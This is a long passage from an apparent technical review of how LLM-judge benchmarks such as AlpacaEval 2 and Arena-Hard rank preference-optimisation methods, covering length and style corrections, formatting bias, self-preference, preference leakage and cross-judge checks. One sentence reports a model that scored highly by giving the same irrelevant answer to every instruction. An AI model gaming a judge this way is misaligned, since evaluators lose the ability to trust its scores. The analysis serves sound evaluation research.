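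Hu and colleagues control for length without a regression. Their AdapAlpaca keeps baseline answers of several lengths for each instruction and shows the judge the one closest in length to the tested model's answer. They used it to test TÜLU 2, a family of open models, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, before and after DPO. DPO improved the models on both AdapAlpaca and ordinary AlpacaEval, but the gain was larger on AlpacaEval, so extra length explains only part of that gain. This method has a clear advantage over a statistical prediction because the judge compares real answers. The drawback is that models with different answer lengths are compared with different baseline answers, and a baseline answer written to be long may also be better.

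Both approaches compare models at equal length, which may be the wrong comparison. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge this as a simplifying assumption. Someone who wants complete installation instructions is better off with the answer that includes every step, but a score that removes the whole length effect gives no credit for the additional steps. Figures from *MTalk-Bench* suggest that people share most of the judges' preference for length, at least in spoken dialogue. Setting the length term to zero removes that shared preference along with the judge's excess. The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena suggests that the correction still does more good than harm on AlpacaEval, where the instructions are short and simple, but there is less reason to trust it on tasks where good answers have to be long.

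*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the regression, with the same three terms, to answers tailored to individual users. Dubois and colleagues tested it only on AlpacaEval, with one judge prompt and English instructions, so anyone who uses it elsewhere should at least repeat the test with concise and detailed prompts.

Removing the length effect leaves other biases in place, so two methods with equal answer lengths can still differ in how well they suit a particular judge. Long answers tend to have headings and lists, but if a model uses them in every answer, their effect ends up in the model term and stays in the score. Style control addresses this by adding terms for such features to the regression. Another bias is a judge's preference for models from its own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this preference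 with a regression, then added a length term for each judge. The judges' scores did rise with length, but the estimates of favouritism hardly changed.

Finally, the LC win rate has become a target. Zhao and colleagues present RainbowPO's main result as a rise in LC win rate. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, use it as their measure of alignment when they plot what a model gains from preference optimisation against what it loses in general ability, though they chose their hyperparameters by a different measure, the share of held-out preference pairs that the model ranks correctly. Selecting methods by LC win rate favours real improvements, but it also favours candidates that receive a large upward adjustment from the regression. In the results from Qu and colleagues, SimPO on Qwen3-8B has a raw win rate of 10.9 and an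 LC win rate of 16.8, so more than a third of the corrected score comes from the adjustment. That adjustment may be entirely right for a model with short answers, but it is an estimate, and its error adds to the luck in the winner's score.

No published comparison shows that a DPO variant won by exploiting the regression, and the large effects in the truncation test came from answers that were deliberately cut short. Readers can still look for warning signs if a paper reports the raw win rate and average answer length beside the LC win rate. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a variant that uses a language model to set DPO's strength for each pair, reports both win rates. If a method leads on both at similar answer lengths, the correction can't have produced its lead. When a method leads only after the correction, as SimPO did on the retrained Llama-3-Instruct, the claim is only as reliable as the estimate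 of $\phi_{m,b}$, which papers almost never report.

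## How formatting, tone and the judge's own preferences affect the choice

Even at equal length, answers from two candidate models can differ in how many headings they use, how friendly they sound and how closely their style resembles the judge's. If these features influence the judge, they can determine which of two otherwise equal methods scores higher.

### How much style and correctness count in Arena-Hard

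Feuer and colleagues changed Arena-Hard's template so that the judge stated a preference on five criteria as well as an overall verdict. They ran it on several GPT models, on versions of Llama-3-8B with different post-training, and on OPT-125M, a very small older model. They then measured how closely each criterion's score tracked the overall score from model to model. These are the correlations, averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet):

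| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Standard deviation across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.040 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.128 |

The correlation for style doesn't prove that judges decide by style. The same judge gives both scores, so it may pick a winner for some other reason and then rate that answer's style to match. "Style" is also vague enough to mean overall quality. When models differ this much, their good qualities also tend to go together. GPT-4's answers are more correct, more complete and better written than OPT-125M's, so all three criteria would correlate with the overall score even if the judge looked at only one.

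Conciseness scores barely correlate with overall scores, so these judges evidently give conciseness little weight. Correctness scores account for about 78% of the variation in overall scores (0.881 squared), so a less correct model can still rank above a more correct one. But the judge also assigns the correctness scores, and it will count a wrong answer as correct if it misses the error. The correlations may also be quite different among candidates trained from one SFT checkpoint, because those candidates differ much less than these models do.

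To learn what causes a verdict, one has to change a single property of the answers and leave the rest alone. Feuer and colleagues did this with the answers of their top-scoring model, a Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. GPT-4o mini rewrote them to be repetitive and bland, as short as possible, or sarcastic, with instructions to keep every factual claim. For a further version, the researchers themselves changed one important fact in each answer, for example by turning "always" into "never". GPT-4o mini then judged all the versions. The last column shows what each loss would mean for a model that had scored 40:

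| Change to the answers | Loss of score | A score of 40 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | 8% | 36.8 |
| One wrong fact | 13% | 34.8 |
| Concise | 63% | 14.8 |
| Sarcastic | 96% | 1.6 |

This is much better evidence than the correlations, but the changes are not equally large, because the sarcastic version alters every sentence and the wrong version alters one fact. GPT-4o mini is also a fairly weak judge and may have missed many of the errors. Whether a judge misses errors or forgives them matters little for choosing a method, since either way a model can make mistakes without lowering its score much.

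Preference optimisation is unlikely to make a model sarcastic, so the score losses for wrong facts and conciseness are the ones that matter here. A method that makes answers fuller but slightly less accurate could easily score higher on Arena-Hard. Feuer and colleagues suspect that a similar effect explains why one fine-tuned 8B model, whose answers they describe as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, ranked above GPT-4. Replacing Arena-Hard's questions with ones from non-technical forums such as AskHistorians barely changed the ranking, which suggests that the scores depend only modestly on subject knowledge. Feuer and colleagues tested only Arena-Hard and caution against assuming that every benchmark with an LLM judge behaves the same way.

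Human raters have a similar weakness. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. According to the summary in *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), raters sometimes scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Replacing the LLM judge with hurried human raters would therefore not solve the problem.

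### Bold text, lists and emojis

In a more detailed study of formatting, Zhang and colleagues first compared how often certain features appeared in preferred and rejected answers. Both human voters on Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 on AlpacaEval tended to choose answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which the human voters did not.

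Better models may simply use more formatting, so they also ran a controlled test. They collected answers that contained a feature, made a copy of each without it, and asked several evaluators to choose. There were 200 such pairs for each feature. An evaluator indifferent to the feature should pick the version that has it about 50% of the time, give or take seven points of sampling error. These are the percentages for three of the evaluators:

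| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1, favours all six features. Bold text won't necessarily win nine comparisons out of ten in practice, because the test compares otherwise identical answers, where even a tiny preference decides the verdict. The same preference may rarely matter when one answer is clearly better, and the test doesn't measure how large a difference in quality formatting can outweigh. Zhang and colleagues do report cases in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content. Candidates in a method comparison are often so close in quality that a small preference could matter.

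ArmoRM, which chose the better preference pairs for Meng and colleagues, is close to neutral on lists and emojis but almost always favours bold text. Its pairs may teach a model to use more bold text, which GPT-4 Turbo then rewards. Some of the 7.9 points that DPO gained from these pairs could have come from formatting, and the LC win rate wouldn't remove that part. The original UltraFeedback labels seem less risky. GPT-4 rated each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and Zhang and colleagues think this reduced the influence of formatting on the labels. The implicit reward of Zephyr-Beta, which was trained on those labels with DPO, tends to disfavour bold text.

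A small number of biased pairs is enough to change a reward model's formatting preferences. Zhang and colleagues took about 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, removed those with bold text or lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the bold version 57.5% of the time and the list version 51% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs that favoured bold text, or 0.7% of the data, raised the rate for bold text to 88%. Adding the same share of pairs that favoured lists raised the rate for lists to 77.5%.

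They then used four reward models, three of them deliberately biased, to choose pairs for DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. The model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and DPO increased both with all four reward models, including the one trained on the cleaned data. Removing formatted examples from a reward model's training data therefore doesn't guarantee that formatting will stay constant during DPO. The experiment didn't compare DPO with its variants, so it doesn't show which of them amplifies formatting most. A team can easily check this for its own candidates by counting headings, list items and bold phrases in the benchmark answers.

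### Style control

Style control tries to remove the effect of formatting from a score after judging. LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced it there in 2024. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the method adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model that turns votes into ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

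Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in model A's answer. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens is 0.02 before normalisation when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 20 and 40. A regression on the votes estimates the model strengths and the style coefficients $\gamma_k$ together, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

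The regression is similar to AlpacaEval's length correction, except that all models share the same style coefficients, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model. If a model puts bold text in every answer, its own results aren't enough to estimate how much the bold text helped, so sharing coefficients allows the estimate to come from other models' results.

LMSYS fitted the regression in three ways:

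| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two models are equally strong, an advantage of one normalised unit in length would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56.2%, while the same advantage in lists would raise it to only 50.8%. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, because long answers tend to contain more lists. So a formatting bias measured without controlling for length will probably look too large.

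The correction still moved some models a long way. Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th, and controlling for both moved it to 10th. Formatting can therefore matter for a model with an unusual style even if its average effect is small.

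These coefficients describe human voters, and an LLM judge needs its own. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, a paper from 2026 on training strong models with data from weaker ones, gives raw and style-controlled Arena-Hard win rates for several preference-optimisation methods. All of the *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) results below are for models with three billion parameters:

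| Model | Arena-Hard score | Starting model | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Raw | 33.8 | 38.0 | 44.3 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Style-controlled | 30.5 | 34.5 | 42.4 | 45.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Raw | 20.2 | 25.5 | 29.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Style-controlled | 22.6 | 24.7 | 29.8 | 32.0 |

Correcting for style doesn't change the order of the methods, but on Qwen it cuts SimPO's lead over DPO from 5.8 points to 3.3, so style may explain about two fifths of the lead. If the margins of error in the paper are 95% intervals, the lead falls from 2.9 standard errors to 1.7 in an unpaired test and is no longer significant. A paired test might still find a difference. On Llama, the lead barely changes, from 1.9 points to 2.2.

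AlpacaEval's correction had the opposite effect on the same two Qwen models, widening SimPO's lead over DPO from 1.0 point on the raw win rate to 4.7 on the LC win rate. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks have different prompts and baselines, and the corrections cover different features. But a team can't assume in advance that a correction will favour a particular method. Reporting only one of these four leads would be misleading.

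Like length control, style control can remove credit for real quality that goes with a certain style. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The list of features that style control adjusts for is also incomplete. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer to the Chatbot Arena regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Arena (formerly LMArena) cautions that a positive tone may be related to better answers.

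Even a very high length-controlled win rate doesn't guarantee useful answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports a rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 for a model that gave the same irrelevant answer to every instruction.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also favour text that it wrote itself, which is called self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by people. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and measured self-preference as the average probability that the model gave to its own summary. They measured self-recognition as the probability it gave to its own summary when asked which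 of the two it had written. On either measure, 0.5 means no effect.

| Judge | Self-preference, XSUM | Self-preference, CNN | Self-recognition, XSUM | Self-recognition, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.912 | 0.672 | 0.747 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.582 | 0.431 | 0.535 | 0.481 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.514 | 0.505 |

GPT-4's high values don't necessarily show bias, because its summaries may have been better than the others. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for quality. But they point out that two models' preferences for their own summaries over each other's often add up to more than one, so on some articles each model favours its own summary, and they can't both be right.

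They also tested whether recognition matters by labelling each summary with its source. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped labels. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels lowered the figure only from 0.94 to 0.89, so most of the preference there must have come from the text itself. They also trained GPT-3.5 on 500 XSUM articles to recognise its own summaries. Its recognition score on that dataset rose from 0.535 to 0.896, and its self-preference score rose from 0.582 to 0.898.

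*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates justified self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference. Much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. The harmful kind appeared mainly on tasks the judge had answered badly. Stronger models answered badly less often, but when they did, they favoured their own answers more strongly. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

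None of the candidates in a method comparison is GPT-4, so self-preference mostly affects scores through the baseline. On AlpacaEval 2, the judge and the baseline are both GPT-4 Turbo. If the judge favours the baseline's answers, every candidate's win rate is too low. This bias cancels out when the candidates are compared with one another, but only partly if one candidate writes more like GPT-4 than the others do, which can happen because of its training data.

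### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the model that produces the training data is related to the judge. The trained model can pick up style and formatting habits from that data, and a related judge may then reward those habits even when they don't improve the answers.

For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Li, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They then compared the fine-tuned models in pairs on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard prompts, using the same three large models as judges.

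Their leakage score measures how much better a student does with its related judge. If the student wins a share $a$ of comparisons under that judge and a share $b$ under the other student's judge, its part of the score is

$$\frac{a - b}{a + b},$$

and the leakage score is the average over the two students. A student that wins 60% of comparisons under its own judge and 40% under the other has a value of 20%. The score is therefore a relative difference and not a number of win-rate points.

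For Mistral-7B, the leakage score averaged over both benchmarks was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The results for Qwen were similar. Leakage therefore doesn't always occur when the same model writes the data and judges the result. Because the score doesn't use human verdicts, it can't show whether a judge is biased or the two judges have different but equally reasonable standards.

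Further tests with Mistral-7B and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair varied the relationship between data and judge:

| Source of the training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by the judge itself | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Answers by a model trained on the judge's answers, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% |
| The same, different instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% |
| Answers by a model in the judge's series | 10.1% | 7.6% |
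| Answers by a model in the judge's family but another series | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Preference labels by the judge, used for DPO | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| Answers by the judge, shown only as examples in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% |

Training on a related model's answers leads to much more leakage than training on its preference labels. The negative values in the last row are probably noise, so a score of two or three per cent may be noise too. Leakage grew with the share of a single model's answers in the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. It was greatest in the smallest student models.

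The judges don't seem to recognise their students, as they did about as well as guessing when asked to identify them. Yet a small classifier could tell which of the three data sources a student had trained on with 82.4% accuracy. In a later test, another model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping the content. Gemini 2.0 was one of the judges in this test because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. The leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting lowered it to 9.8%, so a large part of the leakage comes from surface features.

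Li, Sun and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on a smaller scale. They looked at pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4-family output, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. The rate at which GPT-4 disagreed with people in that model's favour was 17.8 points higher than the rate at which it disagreed the other way. Telling the judge to avoid the bias didn't help. Paraphrasing the answers didn't help either, which is hard to reconcile with the rewriting experiment. Having the judge reason before its verdict lowered the difference to 15.6 points, and an adjustment based on separate labelled data lowered it to 7.3.

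### What leakage means for UltraFeedback and a GPT-4 judge

In the usual comparison, GPT-4 has rated the UltraFeedback answers and GPT-4 Turbo judges the trained models. Of these experiments, the DPO one is closest to that setup, although its labeller and judge were the same model. If a model trained on UltraFeedback has a win rate of 20% on AlpacaEval, a leakage score of 2.7% would mean that an unrelated judge would have given it about 19%. For the same win rate on Arena-Hard, where the leakage score is 7.7%, an unrelated judge would have given it about 17%.

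The true inflation is probably smaller, because GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are related but not identical. When Li, Sun and colleagues switched from the same model to models in the same series in the fine-tuning experiments, leakage fell by about 60% on both benchmarks. If it fell as much with DPO, the inflation would be about 0.4 points on AlpacaEval and 1.1 on Arena-Hard. These estimates are rough because the leakage scores come from contests between two student models, not from comparisons with a GPT-4 baseline.

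All candidates trained on the same pairs share most of this inflation. It can overstate the gain from preference optimisation over the SFT checkpoint, but it distorts the choice between DPO and SimPO only if one of them learns more of the labeller's preferences than the other. Of these methods, Li, Sun and colleagues tested only DPO. ORPO and CPO might be more exposed because their losses contain an SFT term that trains the model to reproduce the preferred answers, and fine-tuning on answers produced far more leakage than DPO did. But several models wrote those answers in UltraFeedback, so the effect could be small.

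The bias doesn't cancel when methods use different data. If one candidate trains on labels from GPT-4 and another on labels from people, a GPT-4 judge may favour the first for reasons unrelated to its loss. The same can happen when only one method uses an extra language model, as SP²DPO does. Researchers comparing methods should report which models wrote the answers, labelled the pairs and judged the results.

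A judge from another company isn't always independent. Liu, Li and colleagues point out in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that developers often train smaller judge models on verdicts from a stronger model such as GPT-4, and that these judges learn to favour the stronger model's answers. An open judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts could therefore have much the same bias as GPT-4.

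Nearly all of these measurements concern judges from 2023 and 2024. They still apply to new AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 scores, because both benchmarks keep GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge. They may be wrong for the newer judges in Arena-Hard v2.0. A team using one of these newer judges can repeat Zhang and colleagues' test by removing the formatting from a few hundred of its candidates' answers and asking the judge to compare each answer with and without formatting, in both orders.

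## Checking the winner with another judge, other prompts and other measures

AlpacaEval's LC win rate has a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, but that figure was calculated across very different models. It is little evidence that the win rate can correctly rank candidates as similar as those trained with DPO and SimPO. A team choosing between such candidates can learn more by retesting the winner with a different judge, different prompts, questions with known answers, or human votes.

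### Why a correlation of 0.98 says little about similar models

Suppose the candidates' true win rates have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the judge's score for each candidate is off by an independent error with a standard deviation of $e$. The correlation between the scores and the true win rates is then

$$r = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + e^2}}.$$

The error includes judge bias that differs between candidates, but not bias they all share. The table assumes an error of 2 points, with quality and error normally distributed. Its last column gives the share of a lead that is real on average, which is the shrinkage factor $B$ from the discussion of chance.

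| True spread $\tau$ | Correlation $r$ | How often the better of two candidates scores higher | Real share of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.98 | 94% | 96% |
| 4 points | 0.89 | 85% | 80% |
| 1.5 points | 0.60 | 70% | 36% |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows, and the correlation falls only because the models are closer together, an effect called range restriction. A spread of 1.5 points is realistic for a comparison of methods. For instance, the four pairwise methods that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B all scored within 2.5 points of each other on Arena-Hard.

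Real data show the same effect. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, measured how well recent judges rank 20 strong models from Chatbot Arena. For the seven judges they ran with their own prompt, the rank correlation with human votes was between 0.67 and 0.78, well below the figures reported for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. They attribute the drop to the models being stronger and closer in quality. Sampling noise must also explain part of it, because they used only 100 instructions, and the 95% interval for the highest of these correlations runs from 0.47 to 0.92.

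A judge can rank models well and still be unreliable on single answers. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, tested judges and reward models on 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes covering 20 models. On the hard prompts, GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judging prompt ranked the models almost exactly as the voters did, with a correlation of 0.96. Yet it picked the answer the voter had preferred only 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably judges only by length. The ranking can be much more accurate than the single verdicts because random errors average out over many prompts, but consistent errors remain and can easily be larger than the gap between two similar models.

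Frick and colleagues also ran an experiment on similar models. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used nine reward models to choose preference pairs from these answers, and trained a copy of Llama with DPO on each set of pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the nine copies and three unmodified models in 12,190 votes. The copies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. On the usual rating scale, the highest-rated copy would beat the lowest-rated one only about 56% of the time.

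The experiment tested which property of a reward model predicts how much people like the model trained with it. The best predictor was the reward model's accuracy on single human votes. How well it ranked the 20 models had almost no correlation with how people rated the trained model. On hard prompts, for example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models with a correlation of 0.95 but agreed with only 57% of single votes. The copy trained with it was rated 1173, slightly below the original model's 1178. InternLM2-7B-Reward had a correlation of 0.76 but agreed with 62% of votes, and its copy was rated 1204.

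Nine copies are too few for a precise estimate, and the measured correlation could be near zero even if the true one were 0.6. Also, the reward models in the experiment choose training pairs, whereas a benchmark judge chooses between finished models. But both have to distinguish between answers of similar quality, and a high correlation across very different models doesn't show that they can.

### The same models under two judges

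A simple check is to have a second judge score the same models. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, did this for their method, UIDPO, and for SimPO. UIDPO keeps the form of SimPO's loss but scores an answer by how evenly its information is spread over the tokens, where SimPO uses the average log-probability. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with UIDPO and with SimPO's published settings. These are the LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

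| Model | Judge: GPT-4 Turbo | Judge: Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 45.8 |
| SimPO | 51.9 | 60.8 |
| UIDPO | 49.0 | 63.2 |

SimPO leads by 2.9 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and UIDPO leads by 2.4 with Llama. Li and Xu put the random error at about ±2.5 points, so either lead could be chance. Overfitting to the judge would also produce this reversal. UIDPO's chosen mixing weight came out best in a sweep scored by the Llama judge, while Meng and colleagues seem to have chosen SimPO's settings on benchmarks that GPT-4 Turbo judges. Each method therefore leads under the judge involved in its tuning. Arena-Hard doesn't fit this pattern, because the Llama judge scored SimPO higher there, at 66.6 against UIDPO's 62.7.

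The benefit of preference optimisation also looks smaller with Llama as the judge, though it is still clear. The Bradley-Terry model can be used to estimate how often one model would beat another from their win rates against the same baseline. By this estimate, SimPO would beat the starting model about 75% of the time with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 65% with Llama. The comparison is rough because the 26.0 comes from the original SimPO paper, so other details of the evaluation may have differed too.

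A larger re-scoring casts more doubt on SimPO's lead. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated new answers from the models that Meng and colleagues had released and used GPT-4.1 to judge them. On Llama-3-Base, SimPO had originally led DPO by 3.8 points in LC win rate, but in the re-scoring DPO led by 9.4 to 6.8. On Mistral-Base, SimPO had led by 6.4 points, but DPO led by 5.1 to 4.3 in the re-scoring. The standard errors are about 1.3 points on Llama and 0.8 on Mistral, so these results are only weak evidence that DPO is better, but they no longer show an advantage for SimPO.

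The judge may not be the only cause. When Meng and colleagues scored DPO on Llama-3-Base, its LC win rate was higher than its raw win rate (18.2 against 15.5), but Pang and colleagues report an LC win rate much lower than the raw one (9.4 against 16.8). This suggests that DPO's answers in the second paper were longer relative to the baseline's, which a different chat template or stopping rule could cause. Pang and colleagues' tables also have small inconsistencies; for example, SimPO's raw win rate is 14.0 in one table and 13.2 in another.

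Changing the prompts can matter as much as changing the judge. Pang and colleagues propose MixDPO, which applies the DPO loss to pairs with clearly different ratings and ordinary supervised fine-tuning to pairs with nearly equal ones. For Llama-3-Base models judged by GPT-4.1, MixDPO has by far the highest LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (14.4, against 9.4 for DPO). On Arena-Hard, with the same judge, it scores 16.6, below DPO's 20.4. A team using only one of these benchmarks would adopt or reject MixDPO depending on which one it chose.

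LSC-DPO held up on other prompts. Qu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on Anthropic-HH and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the dataset's preferred ones. LSC-DPO won about 79% of comparisons on the harmlessness prompts and 82 to 87% on the helpfulness prompts, more than DPO and two related variants. This is moderate evidence for the method, but Qu and colleagues retrained the models and tuned LSC-DPO's settings on that dataset, and the judge was again from the GPT-4 family.

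### When the SFT checkpoint came first

Qu and colleagues considered adding Arena-Hard to their evaluation in the LSC-DPO paper, but OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo that served as its judge. In an appendix, they tested GPT-4.1 as a replacement by scoring the Llama-3-Base models that Meng and colleagues had released. Every model trained with preference optimisation scored below the SFT checkpoint it started from.

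The table compares their results with earlier ones for the same models. The first column of scores is from Meng and colleagues, the second from Pang and colleagues, and the last two from Qu and colleagues.

| Model | v0.1, GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | v0.1, GPT-4.1 (February 2026) | v0.1, GPT-4.1 (October 2026) | v2.0, GPT-4.1 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 3.3 | 3.9 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
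| CPO | 5.8 | 12.8 | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 20.4 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.2 | 18.9 | 14.5 | 1.4 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 20.6 | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 14.4 | 12.4 | 1.1 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 0.5 |

Taken at face value, the October figures mean that preference optimisation made the model worse and that the old judge's scores had hidden this. Chance can't explain the figures, since the 95% intervals on v0.1 are about ±2 points. A change of judge doesn't explain them well either. Seven of the nine models score within 4.4 points of their original v0.1 results and rank in a similar order (correlation 0.82). Nearly all of the change comes from the SFT checkpoint, which gains 23 points, and CPO, which gains 17. GPT-4.1 would have to score those two models far higher than GPT-4 Turbo did while scoring the rest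 about the same. Yet when Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 on the same benchmark, the SFT checkpoint came last with 3.9. Counting ties as half a win raises that only to 7.8.

Other evidence suggests that 26.4 is too high for this checkpoint. Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had much more extensive training, scored 22.3 with the original judge. Feuer and colleagues report 9.2 for a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on UltraChat, the same data as the SFT checkpoint. The SFT model that Qu and colleagues trained themselves had a raw win rate of 3.7% on AlpacaEval 2.

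Decoding is an unlikely cause. A different temperature might move a score by a few points, but it is unlikely to move one model's score by 23 points and another's by 0.4. A faulty chat template normally lowers a score, and the suspicious scores here are too high. The template could be the cause only if it had lowered the SFT checkpoint's score in both earlier evaluations, which is possible if Pang and colleagues reused the original settings.

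The simplest explanation for the SFT score is that the evaluation loaded the wrong checkpoint, but that wouldn't explain CPO's rise. The same two models also lead on v2.0, which has different prompts, so a single faulty batch of answers can't be the cause. The cause is still unclear, but reading a few dozen of the SFT checkpoint's answers, or having both judges score the same stored answers, would probably reveal it.

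Qu and colleagues conclude that the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones, and they leave Arena-Hard out of their main results. They didn't score their own method, LSC-DPO, on Arena-Hard, so we don't know how well it would have done.

The result is therefore weak evidence that preference optimisation harmed these models. The table does show that SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard v0.1 is unstable. It was 7.5 points in the original evaluation, 3.8 in October 2026 and −0.2 in February 2026. The v2.0 scores can't help rank the methods, because a model with a 2% win rate wins only about ten of 500 comparisons.

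### Questions with known answers

A test with known answers needs no judge. Feuer and colleagues combined 19 such tests into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 questions on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then measured what DPO does to three versions of Llama-3-8B. The versions differ in their SFT data (Tülu, Magpie or UltraChat), and all three received DPO training on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the score before and after DPO:

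| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The margins of error are about 0.5 points for world knowledge, 3.5 for instruction following and 0.3 for safety. In all three cases, Arena-Hard scores rise and world knowledge falls by more than chance would explain. Magpie's Arena-Hard score more than doubles. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. Safety improves substantially only for Magpie.

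Selecting by Arena-Hard alone would favour Magpie with DPO, but the Tülu model without any DPO does better on all three groups of tests, despite scoring 4.3 on Arena-Hard. This difference mostly reflects the SFT data, and methods trained from one checkpoint would show smaller contrasts. It still shows how differently models can rank on the two kinds of measure. Feuer and colleagues also tried methods other than DPO, and some did better, most notably ORPO, but none improved on the SFT model in every respect.

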